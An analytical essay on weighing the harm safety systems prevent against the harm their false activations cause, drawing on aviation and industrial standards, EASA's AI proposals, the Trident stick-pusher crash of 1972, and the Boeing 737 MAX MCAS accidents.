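In *Equipment, Systems, and Installations in Part 23 Airplanes* (1999), the FAA applied something close to the expected-harm version to small aeroplanes. It wrote that the safety gains from widespread use of new equipment "should be much greater than the accidents that might result" from its failure or malfunction. The agency expected a gain even if looser standards led to more equipment failures. Pilot error caused most accidents, often because pilots lost track of terrain or weather. Terrain warnings and weather displays could help, but reliability standards borrowed from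 airliners had made them too expensive for many owners.

The FAA was defending its own fleet-wide policy here. It didn't require each manufacturer to prove that a product would save more people than it killed. It also left the sentence out of the main text of the current revision, AC 23.1309-1E, which the FAA still listed as active in December 2025.

That revision, the FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), keeps the policy. It divides small aeroplanes into four classes and limits catastrophic failures to one per million, 10 million, 100 million or a billion flight hours, depending on the class. The loosest limit applies to a typical single-engine piston aeroplane of up to 6,000 pounds, and the strictest to commuter aircraft.

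The one-in-a-million limit comes from a calculation much like the one used for Concorde. Light single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in restricted visibility, and systems caused about a tenth of them. The FAA assumed ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aeroplane and divided the resulting allowance, about one accident per 100,000 hours, equally among them.

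One fatal accident per 10,000 hours is 100 per million hours. Suppose a terrain display would prevent one in 20 of these accidents (an invented share) and cause one accident per million hours, the most the limit allows. It would prevent five accidents for each one it caused. Tightening the limit to one per billion hours could prevent at most one more accident per million hours, but all five would still happen if the higher price stopped owners from buying the display.

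As evidence, the FAA cites a study of Capstone, a demonstration programme for new cockpit equipment in Alaska. The study found a significant safety benefit and fewer accidents, but the FAA gives no figures. Much of the equipment the FAA has in mind informs the pilot and has no authority over the controls, so the result is little evidence that a function that can push the nose down is safe.

Missing or false information can still be fatal. In the agency's sample assessment for the lightest class flying on instruments, losing every display of the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank) is rated catastrophic, as is a false attitude display without warning. Losing only the main display is rated major. A pilot can turn to another instrument when the main screen goes blank, but may trust a plausible false horizon and fly into the ground.

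In 2016 the FAA adopted a policy that explicitly requires the benefits of some optional safety equipment to outweigh the risk (General Aviation News, 2016). Examples include terrain warnings, fire extinguishing systems and autopilots. The policy's simplest route to approval is for equipment whose failure would have only a minor effect, where weighing benefits against risk matters least. A separate section covers equipment whose failure would be more serious.

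### Factories and cars

Engineers in the process industries first estimate how often an accident would happen without protection, a step the airliner rules do not require. They then compare this with the rate they are prepared to tolerate. If a vessel would burst once in 100 years without protection and the owners will tolerate once in 10,000 years, the protection may fail on at most one demand in 100. This method follows IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for plants such as refineries.

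These standards put less emphasis on the harm a malfunction causes. IEC 61508 classifies a failure as dangerous if it prevents the safety function from acting when needed, and as safe if it triggers the function and takes the plant to its designated safe state. This classification is reasonable for a burner that can go out harmlessly, but a single-engine aircraft cannot safely shut down its engine just after take-off. Many plants fall between these cases because a needless shutdown leads to a restart, which can be hazardous.

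Under IEC 61508, a component can score better by having more failures that trigger unneeded action, which the standard counts as safe. One of its measures, the safe failure fraction, is the share of failures that are safe, or dangerous but automatically detected. Suppose a component has ten safe failures and ten undetected dangerous ones per billion hours, so the fraction is 50%. If a redesign raises the safe failures to 90 and changes nothing else, the fraction rises to 90%, and a simple component may qualify for a higher safety grade without a backup. It must still meet a separate limit on dangerous failures, and engineers may be able to use field data instead of the fraction. But a designer who looks only at the fraction has no reason to avoid needless shutdowns.

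IEC 61511 partly corrects this by requiring designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of needless shutdowns for each function and to identify states that are safe separately but hazardous together. A team that also treats the shutdown as a possible cause of accidents would catch a function that does net harm, but a team could miss it if it assumes a shutdown is harmless because it is called "safe", particularly if it sets the limit on needless shutdowns only to protect production.

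ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, starts from possible malfunctions, as the aviation rules do. Developers rate how badly a malfunction could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily those involved could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings give a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no special level. A malfunction that causes sudden hard braking on a motorway can rate highly because the driver behind may have no time to react. Losing automatic emergency braking usually rates much lower because the driver can still brake.

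ISO 26262 handles human recovery better than the aviation method. It has separate classes for situations that at least 99% of people could control, those that 90% to 99% could, and those that fewer than 90% could, so a 50% chance of recovery falls in the third class. An assessment under the standard would identify an automatic brake that a faulty circuit triggers too often, but it wouldn't compare the harm from those false activations with the crashes that the brake prevents.

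It also leaves out harmful actions that occur without a malfunction. A car may brake for a shadow because its camera and software, working as specified, cannot tell the shadow from a pedestrian. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this problem as "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for conditions that make the function act wrongly, then change the function or restrict where it operates. They also test for dangerous conditions they haven't thought of.

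Developers using ISO 21448 choose their own criterion for acceptable risk. They can require a positive risk balance, meaning less harm overall with the function than without it, which is the expected-harm version of the claim. A developer who does so should detect a function that does net harm if the tests include the conditions that make the function misfire. If the developer sets only a maximum rate of false braking, the assessment has the same gap as an airliner's.

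### Machine learning in aircraft

An aircraft function trained on examples can make the same kind of mistake as the car. It may misread an unfamiliar runway and act needlessly even though every component works. The severity classes still apply, because a needless dive has the same effect whether engineers wrote the function by hand or trained it. The rate is harder to estimate, because tables of component failures don't include misread runways.

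The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. The September paper doesn't mention this second proposal.

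The 2025 proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that cooperate with them (Level 2). At Level 1, an unneeded action takes the form of bad advice, which a person can ignore. Level 2 systems can also decide and act automatically under human oversight, so an unneeded action may take effect before anyone objects. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and calls for workable arrangements for training, override and recovery.

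EASA also lists questions for regulators to ask applicants, including what risk the AI system introduces and whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme cases. A thorough answer would cover the system acting when it isn't needed, but EASA doesn't ask about this specifically. It also doesn't suggest asking whether the new risk is smaller than the risk removed, although it says that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety.

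Other restrictions may matter more in the short term. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal initially limits how critical a learned function may be, and bars safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. The first restriction limits the harm from a misfire, and the second ensures that the version that flies is the one that was tested. These restrictions may not last. In June 2026 EASA issued a draft of its next guidance paper for ten weeks of consultation. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where a system may operate with little or no human intervention, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

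### An assessment template

An assessor can fill the gap in these rules by comparing the harm a safety system prevents with the harm its malfunctions cause. The template below uses the quantities from the break-even formula.

| Harm prevented | Harm caused |
|---|---|
| The hazard, and how often it arises (*d*) | Each way the function could act without need, with or without a fault, and how often (*m*) |
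| The chance that the function fails to act (*q*), including hidden faults | The chance that people notice an unneeded action and recover, at the worst moment as well as on average |
| Average harm averted per successful action (*b*), after subtracting any harm from the action itself | Average harm per unneeded action (*c*), and the severity class of the worst credible effect |
| Evidence: accident records, tests on real or simulated demands, and the lowest plausible benefit | Evidence: fault trees, hours in service, trials with unprepared operators, and the highest plausible harm |
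| Alternatives considered, including no function: what each would prevent, and when it would be ready | Alternatives considered, including no function: the new harm each would cause |

For the engine cut-off in the light aircraft, *b* is small, so the left-hand column would be nearly empty, while the right-hand column would include a fatal crash after take-off. The builder might then consider connecting the same sensor to a warning light, which would give the pilot the same information. A false reading would then turn on the light instead of stopping the engine.

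## Stick pushers: separate limits for failing to act and acting wrongly

A stick pusher forces an aircraft's control column forward when the wing is about to stall. An airliner may enter an unrecoverable stall if the pusher fails to act, but a pusher that acts without need can drive a healthy airliner into the ground. Regulators set widely different limits for the two malfunctions.

### The deep stall

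A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too large. The air stops following the wing's upper surface, and the wing loses much of its lift. In older aircraft, the disturbed air shook the airframe, which warned the pilot. The nose then dropped by itself, reducing the angle and starting the recovery. The AAIB's *Report of the Public Inquiry* (1973), the official British report on a 1972 airliner crash, points out that this warning could not be false because it was part of the stall.

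Jet designers removed many of these natural signs to make aircraft more efficient. Some also put the horizontal tail on top of the fin, where a stalled wing can block the air flowing to the elevators, the hinged surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. In this condition, called a deep stall, the pilot can push the column fully forward and the elevators will move, but the air reaching them is too slow and turbulent for them to bring the nose down. Manufacturers developed stick pushers after crashes of aircraft with this tail design, according to SKYbrary's *Stall Protection Systems (SPS)* (2025).

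The Trident, a three-engined British jet, had a high tail of this kind. At the stall its nose dipped slightly and then rose quickly, which took the wing further into the stall. The crew might not recover even if the stall began high up. The Aviation Safety Network lists a Trident that crashed near Felthorpe, in eastern England, in June 1966 after beginning a test stall at 11,600 feet.

The Trident's designers replaced the missing signs with two devices. A stick shaker vibrated the control columns several degrees before the stall. If the pilots didn't respond, a compressed-air ram pushed the columns forward just before the stall, while the elevators still worked. The pilots then had to complete the recovery themselves. If they let the angle of attack rise again, both devices would activate again.

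The shaker and the pusher had different voting rules, which set how many sensors must agree before a device acts. The Trident had a probe on each side of the fuselage to measure the angle of attack. Either probe could start the shaker, but both had to agree before the pusher would act. The designers accepted some false shakes to avoid missing a stall, but wanted false pushes to be much rarer.

### Davies's two calculations

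D. P. Davies, chief test pilot of Britain's Air Registration Board, flew the Board's certification tests of the Trident. He explained how reliable a stick pusher had to be in *Handling the Big Jets* (first published in 1967, third edition by 1971). Peter Lemme, a former Boeing engineer, quotes the passage on his site, Satcom Guru.

For failure to act, Davies assumed that an airliner stalls once in 100,000 flights and that the pusher fails on one stall in 100. Multiplying the two gives one possible catastrophe in 10 million flights. He considered this acceptable because certifiers already assumed the same rate for failures during blind landings.

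He limited how often a stick pusher could act when it wasn't needed, based on how violently the aircraft would respond. A modest upset, in which the occupants become weightless at worst (zero g), could happen once in 100,000 flights. A severe upset, with significantly negative g but loads the structure could withstand, could happen only once in 10 million. He noted that autopilots had to meet similar limits, and that even the firmest opponents of stick pushers never seemed to question the limits for autopilots.

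The pusher is allowed to fail fairly often when it should act because, like a cargo-fire suppression system, it is rarely needed. But a false push can happen on any flight.

By Davies's figures, 100 aircraft would stall in 10 million flights. If every stall without a pusher were fatal, a pusher that failed once in 100 stalls would save 99 of those aircraft. A pusher that failed once in 1,000 stalls would save, on average, about one more. Davies's limit for severe upsets would allow one in the same 10 million flights, while a limit of one in 100 flights would allow 100,000.

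Davies's limits also allow 100 modest upsets in those 10 million flights, about as many as the genuine pushes. If every modest upset were fatal, the pusher would destroy slightly more aircraft than it saved. The favourable balance depends on pilots surviving nearly all of these upsets and on Davies's stall rate. If pilots stalled only once in 10 million flights, a single fatal severe upset would cancel the pusher's benefit.

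Whether a modest upset is survivable depends on the aircraft's height. If a push holds the aircraft at zero g for two seconds, it ends up 64 feet below its original path and sinking 64 feet per second faster than before. If the pilots then pull up at 1.5 g, they need another four seconds and about 130 feet to cancel the extra descent rate. The total loss of more than 190 feet is trivial in cruise but probably fatal if the push begins 150 feet above the ground.

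### The FAA's guidance

The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (AC 25-7D, 2018) deals with ground contact separately. The agency lists the circular as active, with one later change. The circular calls a pusher a "stall identification system" because the push gives pilots an unmistakable sign of a stall when the aircraft has no natural one.

| Event | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
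|---|---|
| Pusher fails, on an aircraft with an unacceptable natural stall | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pusher fails, on an aircraft that needs it only to mark the stall | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unneeded push of any kind | 1 in 100,000 |
| Unneeded push that exceeds the structure's limit load | 1 in 10 million |
| Unneeded push that exceeds its ultimate load | 1 in 1 billion |
| Unneeded push that could cause a catastrophic collision with the ground | 1 in 1 billion |

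The limit load is the greatest load engineers expect in service, and the ultimate load is normally one and a half times as large. For an aircraft with an unacceptable natural stall, the FAA wants a stall and a failed pusher to coincide no more than once in a billion hours. It accepts a pusher failure rate of one in 10,000 hours, which implies about one stall in 100,000 hours. That stall rate is close to Davies's, but the FAA's target for the combination is about 100 times stricter than his if flights last an hour.

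No single failure may cause an unneeded push, however rare that failure is. The FAA gives two reasons for this ban and for the general limit of one in 100,000 hours. They protect the flight, and they "maintain crew confidence in the system". (Whether MCAS should have counted as a stall identification system, and so come under this ban, is a question for the next section.)

When assessing structural loads and ground contact, manufacturers must assume that pilots do nothing for three seconds after recognising an unwanted push. They may assume one second during take-off and final approach, when pilots are more alert. Turbulence should not set off the pusher.

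To keep an unneeded push from causing a collision with the ground, the FAA prefers to limit the pusher's authority, for example by shortening its stroke, so that the push barely changes the flight path. The push must still be hard to resist, and the FAA has accepted forces of 50 to 80 pounds, applied almost instantly. The push must also lower the angle of attack enough that the aircraft is unlikely to stall again immediately. If a manufacturer can't limit the effect this way, the probability of an unneeded push that could cause a collision with the ground must meet the one-in-a-billion limit.

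The FAA says that switching the pusher off near the ground would not normally be acceptable. The reason seems to be that this would remove the protection where pilots have the least room to recover without it. In its guidance on arming, the FAA says that the pusher should work from the moment the main wheels leave the runway, and that a stall during lift-off or the initial climb would probably be catastrophic.

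A height cut-off also does not protect against a false push just above it. If the pusher switched off below 100 feet, a false push at 120 feet could still make the aircraft lose the 190 feet in the example above. The cut-off would need a timer or a height sensor, and a fault in either could leave the pusher off for the whole flight.

The FAA does allow narrower exceptions. A pusher may disarm itself when a stall is extremely unlikely, such as at high airspeed, or when a push would endanger the flight, such as while the pilot is following instrument guidance to escape wind shear.

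It also advises against protection that an aircraft doesn't need. If an aircraft's natural stall is acceptable at some flap positions, the pusher need not operate at those positions, because the extra complexity and exposure to malfunction "would not warrant" it. This is the alternatives version of the claim, where the better alternative is for the pusher not to operate at those flap positions.

A stall warning may do harm even if it cannot move the controls. The FAA reports that false warnings near lift-off have led pilots to abandon take-offs at high speed, and that some of the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. It therefore wants faults to show up as early in the take-off as possible if they could cause a false warning.

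Both pilots should have a quick way to switch the pusher off and cancel a push in progress, and the cockpit should show clearly when the pusher is off. Being able to switch it off protects against a pusher that wrongly keeps pushing, but it also lets the pilots disable one that is working correctly.

### BEA Flight 548

On 18 June 1972, the crew of British European Airways Flight 548, a Trident, disabled a stick pusher that was working correctly. The aircraft had just left London Heathrow for Brussels and was climbing through turbulent cloud on autopilot.

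The Trident's wings had droops, movable surfaces along the front edge that let it fly slowly without stalling. Pilots were supposed to leave them extended until the aircraft reached 225 knots. At 162 knots and 1,772 feet, someone moved the lever that retracted them, which raised the stalling speed by about 30 knots.

Two seconds later the pusher acted and the autopilot disconnected. The nose dropped and the push ended, but nobody extended the droops or held the column forward, so the angle of attack rose again. The pusher acted a second time after eight seconds and a third time three seconds after that. One second later, someone pulled the lever that disabled it. A National Archives photograph shows the lever in the pulled position, as investigators found it in the wreckage.

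The aircraft pitched up, entered a deep stall and hit a field near Staines 22 seconds after the lever was pulled. All 118 people on board died.

The inquiry concluded that someone had pulled the lever deliberately, because the crew had not realised that the droops were retracted. There was no cockpit voice recorder to capture what the crew said as it happened. They may have taken the pushes for a malfunction, and the inquiry examined how far Trident pilots trusted the system.

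Its records list ten pushes on BEA's Tridents between 1965 and 1973, two of them on the ground. Of the eight in flight, four were certainly genuine, including those on Flight 548, a fifth very probably was, and three were false. Two of the false pushes affected the same aircraft in February 1966, and the third came after the accident, so no Trident had made a false push in flight for more than six years before the crash. By then the Trident had flown more than half a million hours with passengers, which suggests a rate of about one false push in 250,000 hours. That would meet the FAA's present limit for ordinary unneeded pushes, although two events are too few for a firm estimate.

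The shaker had a worse record. Pilots reported 1.7 shakes per thousand hours in 1966 and 0.65 in 1972, and regarded nearly all of them as false. Some were probably genuine. Two pilots who gave evidence realised only while describing their experiences that the aircraft had probably been close to a stall.

Pilots therefore experienced the shaker much more often than the pusher, and the shaker's reputation may have affected their trust in both. Before a modification in 1966, pilots were instructed to respond to a false shake by pulling the lever that also disabled the pusher. The modification added indicators that let them isolate one side of the shaker and keep the pusher working.

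The inquiry rejected the suggestion that most pilots would have disabled the pusher as soon as they felt a shake. But it doubted that pilots had learned enough about the difference between the stick shaker and the stick pusher, so they might have been more likely to treat a doubtful push as false. The AAIB report states that the pusher's record justified trusting it, although such trust was probably too much to expect of this crew at that moment.

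Distrust therefore plausibly contributed to the crash, but this is unproven. The crew had other reasons to be confused. BEA told pilots in its training notes that the pusher always acted after the stall warning, which implied a useful interval between them. But retracting the droops at too low a speed triggers the shake and the push about half a second apart. Several lights and an audible alarm also came on at almost the same time. The inquiry members tried the sequence in a simulator and agreed that the two pilots at the controls would have struggled to find the fault. They also believed that the captain was in pain from a heart condition that had impaired his reasoning.

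Two years earlier, another Trident crew had survived a similar error. In May 1970 the front-edge surfaces of a Trident bound for Naples retracted at 175 knots, and the shaker and pusher operated. The captain disconnected the autopilot, gained speed, found the lever in the wrong position and extended the surfaces again. He had good visibility, which the crew of Flight 548 lacked.

The break-even formula treats the rate of unneeded action, *m*, and the chance of failure to act, *q*, as separate quantities, but Flight 548 shows how they can be linked. If false alarms lead pilots to switch a device off, a higher *m* will also raise *q*, and a bench test of the equipment will not reveal this effect. A shaker with a poor record may even lead pilots to distrust a pusher with a good one.

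The inquiry also considered preventing the error that made the pusher necessary. A mechanical lock held the droop lever while the flaps were extended by more than 7 degrees, but nothing held it once the flaps were up. A lock controlled by airspeed would have closed this gap. The inquiry found that before 1970 a designer who added one could fairly have been accused of excessive caution, since every such device adds complication. It concluded that "one cannot baulk everything", using "baulk" to mean a lock of this kind. That is a reasonable defence of the original design, but it is weaker after the Naples flight, which showed that the droops could retract too early in ordinary service.

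### The Pilatus PC-12

A recent fault in the Pilatus PC-12/47E, a single-engine turboprop, shows that a pusher can still act at a bad moment. During a test flight, the pilots flew manoeuvres close to zero g. When they later landed with the flaps at 40 degrees, the stall protection system triggered at a higher airspeed than expected, activating the voice warning, the shaker and the pusher.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0271* (2025), which took effect on 16 December 2025, warned that the fault could reduce safety margins, add to the pilot's workload and possibly reduce control of the aircraft. It gave owners 12 months to install corrected software and required new pilot procedures. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pilatus Aircraft Ltd. Airplanes* (2026), published that March, proposed the same remedy for 265 aircraft registered in the United States, at an estimated cost of $340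 each. The FAA later adopted the rule, describing the fault as the system "engaging when not appropriate".

The same software was already on aircraft that Pilatus had delivered. According to SKYbrary, a modern pusher normally has at least two computers, which must agree before it acts. This protects against a fault in one computer, but if both run the same faulty program, they may make the same mistake. The Trident's two probes did not have to contend with this weakness of voting.

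EASA did not order owners to switch the pusher off while they waited for the update. For up to a year, pilots could fly with a known risk of an unneeded push, but they kept their stall protection. Neither agency published a calculation comparing the two risks. Keeping the pusher on was probably sensible, since the only reported case followed unusual manoeuvres on a test flight, whereas any pilot can let an aircraft get too slow.

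## The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down when the angle of attack became large, much as a stick pusher does. Boeing added it to improve the plane's handling near a stall. Between October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it on three flights, two of which crashed.

### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing found early in the design work that these tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). A pilot who tightens a turn normally has to pull increasingly hard on the control column, which discourages pulling too far. If the nose starts to rise by itself, the column feels lighter and the pilot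 can more easily pull the wing into a stall.

Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

The first version of MCAS was for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed unacceptable stall behaviour at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that. Slower air pushes less on the tail, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

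In its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the European regulator EASA concluded from flight tests that the MAX needs MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stalls and pitch control. But the tests also confirmed that the aircraft is stable without MCAS and can still fly and land safely if MCAS is lost.

In an earlier review, however, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a group of experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, could not completely rule out that MCAS and two related functions worked as stall protection (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). Its evidence was limited because, in certification tests without the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, Boeing had continued stalls only until one second after the stick shaker started.

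EASA's finding is the better evidence on whether a MAX can fly safely without MCAS, because it came later and is based on the agency's own flight tests. It does not establish whether MCAS counted as a stick pusher under the FAA's guidance, which also covers pushers that only indicate a stall.

If MCAS counted as a stick pusher, it was subject to the ban on pushers that a single failure can trigger. JATR pointed out that MCAS would not have complied, so Boeing and the FAA would have had to change the design, however mild they thought an unneeded activation would be.

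Boeing rated a failure of MCAS to act when needed as minor, and allowed one such failure per 1,000 flight hours.

### How one false reading became a dive

The 737 has a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle of attack, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. If that vane read too high, MCAS responded as though the aircraft were close to a stall. It moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full 2.5-degree movement took about nine seconds.

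Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheels. But releasing a switch also reset MCAS (FAA, 2020), and if the false reading continued, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Each time, it moved the stabilizer by the same amount, starting from wherever the last movement had left it.

A pilot who reversed only part of each movement therefore left the stabilizer further nose-down after each activation. If the pilot reversed 2 degrees out of every 2.5, the stabilizer would be 2 degrees further nose-down after four activations. Repeated activations could move it so far that the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevators.

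Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, a cutout switch stopped electric nose-down trim if a pilot pulled back firmly on the column. Boeing bypassed this cutout for MCAS because a pilot approaching a stall in a tight turn is already pulling back, so the cutout would have disabled MCAS when it was supposed to work. But a pilot fighting a malfunction would also pull back, and MCAS could not distinguish between the two situations.

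Two switches on the central console stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, leaving the crew to turn a trim wheel by hand. The wheel gets harder to turn as the plane flies faster and as the stabilizer moves further out of position, so it was hardest to turn when the pilots most needed it.

### Three flights with the same malfunction

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a left vane that read about 20 degrees too high. Mechanics had just installed this replacement vane, which had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off and continued for the whole flight. The left-hand airspeed and altitude readings were also too low, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct them.

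After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots countered it several times before realising that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew then trimmed by hand and landed at Jakarta. The NTSB records that the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light for the control-feel system.

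The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air Flight 610. The left vane still read about 20 degrees too high, and the stick shaker again started during take-off. The pilots asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and speed. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated. They later extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, but then retracted them again.

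MCAS acted more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew countered each movement with electric trim, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right one. The first MCAS activation lasted nine seconds, and the captain partly reversed it. He fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

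The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the FAA had told pilots to do after the Lion Air crash. This stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests someone had switched it back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

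The Denpasar flight shows that pilots could recover, but it is weak evidence that most would. The crew needed several MCAS activations to identify the problem, and the captain switched the trim back on once before leaving it off. The Ethiopian crew also used the right switches, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that this did not end the emergency.

### Why Boeing rated the malfunction as major

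Boeing rated an unneeded MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. It expected them to notice the stabilizer moving, hold the nose up with the column, trim away the force and, if the movement continued, follow the runaway stabilizer procedure.

According to JATR, the usual assumption is that pilots take one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. In four seconds MCAS would move the stabilizer a little over one degree, which Boeing thought pilots could easily manage. JATR found no studies to support the assumed times, and it cited a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

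FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would immediately use trim to relieve high control forces. But the assumed response times came from rules for test pilots, who know which fault to expect and how to respond. An airline pilot on an ordinary flight knows neither. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) also found that in early 2016 Boeing had removed a description of MCAS from the draft manual for airline pilots, so many of them would not have known that the function existed.

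Boeing asked pilots to assess an unneeded MCAS activation in a simulator, but engineers only made the stabilizer move and did not simulate a faulty vane. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and watched the nose drop. They did not experience the stick shaker, conflicting airspeeds or altitude warnings that appeared before MCAS activated on all three real flights.

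The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. The stick shaker was a particularly bad distraction because it warned of a stall, which pilots respond to by lowering the nose, when a false MCAS activation required them to raise it.

Accounts differ on how far the stabilizer moved in the tests. Boeing told the NTSB that the pilots had assessed movement to the maximum MCAS authority. The pilots repeated the assessment after Boeing decided in March 2016 to extend the function to low speeds, and left the severity class unchanged. But JATR found no documented safety analysis of any MCAS software version later than the one with only high-speed values. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the stabilizer had never moved the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator tests.

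With a limit of 0.6 degrees, the stabilizer would have stopped moving after just over two seconds, before a pilot who took four seconds had responded. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, the outcome depended much more on how fast the pilot reacted. A severity class that made sense for the 0.6-degree design could therefore be wrong for the 2.5-degree one.

Boeing also decided that several activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully trim the aircraft after each. The assessment therefore left out the malfunction's most dangerous feature, its repeated activation. The Ethiopian captain's first correction was incomplete, and the Lion Air crew kept up with the movements for several minutes before falling behind.

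Boeing also missed the problem in a separate analysis of combined failures, but for a different reason. The analysis covered the worst case for the vanes, in which one stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated this case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made false readings from a single vane much more dangerous, and that fault is far more likely than both vanes failing.

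The major rating affected the design. If Boeing had rated an unneeded activation as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out using only one vane. JATR found that MCAS had neither sensor voting nor a limit on its authority that matched the hazard. It also found that Boeing violated its own design instructions by relying on pilots before trying to remove the hazard.

The malfunction may even have been rare enough to meet the major class's limit of one in 100,000 flight hours. The MAX fleet grew to fewer than 400 aircraft in the 22 months before the second crash, so it had probably flown roughly a million hours. Three known unneeded activations in that time would be about one in 330,000 hours. A more reliable vane would have helped, but the larger error was to treat a potentially fatal malfunction as manageable.

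JATR thought that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to a unit of about 1,500 people within Boeing. The FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. Information about MCAS was also scattered across several documents, which made it hard for FAA specialists to see how the function had changed.

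### The thousandfold discount

Boeing gave a stricter rating, "hazardous", to an unneeded MCAS activation outside the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which airliners usually fly. A hazardous event may occur at most once in 10 million flight hours. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the rate of the fault by the chance that the aircraft would be outside the normal envelope at the time, which it assumed was one in 1,000. A fault that occurred once in 10,000 hours could therefore pass.

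Such a discount suits a failure to act, as with the cargo-fire system, because losing MCAS does no harm until a pilot flies into the conditions where it is needed. An unneeded activation can happen outside those conditions. If a vane falsely indicates a high angle of attack during an ordinary climb, MCAS activates immediately. The discount removes 999 out of every 1,000 such events from the hazardous calculation.

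Boeing could argue that it had counted those 999 events separately, as malfunctions in normal flight. That is fair if the malfunction is milder there, but the argument then depends almost entirely on the major rating, which assumed that pilots would recover promptly.

The calculation also treats the fault and the unusual flight condition as independent, although the fault can cause the condition. On both accident flights, MCAS drove the aircraft out of normal flight into a dive. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and always does this, the aircraft leaves the normal envelope with an active fault at that same rate, 1,000 times as often as the hazardous class allows.

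JATR also objected to the source of the figure. Boeing took it from FAA flight-test guidance, where, in JATR's view, it was meant to help choose which handling tests to fly. Using it to calculate whether a system met its safety limit was not standard industry practice.

### The decision to keep flying

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It described the effects of a false vane reading and told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure, leaving the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. Boeing began to change the software.

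In early December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying with MCAS active while Boeing worked on the fix. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, criticised this decision.

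Most of the predicted crashes were far in the future, when thousands of the aircraft would be flying, so the estimate was a less obvious reason to ground the fleet than it sounds. Suppose the FAA expected 15 crashes over 30 years in a fleet averaging 4,000 aircraft (both figures are invented). That is one crash for every 8,000 years of service by a single aircraft. A fleet of 400 would have one crash about every 20 years, and the chance of a crash in the next three months would be a little over 1%.

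The second crash came about three months later. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but more likely the estimate was too low. Any such estimate depends heavily on how many crews will recover, and in December 2018 the only known cases were one recovery and one crash. The directive should have improved crews' odds of recovering, but nobody yet knew by how much.

Alternatives included grounding the fleet and disabling MCAS until the new software was ready. Boeing had rated the loss of MCAS as minor, which suggested that flying without it for a few months would add little risk. But the MAX would not have fully complied with the handling rules, and Boeing would have needed a way to disable MCAS without also removing the pilots' electric trim. EASA had also not yet done the tests that later confirmed the aircraft could fly safely without MCAS.

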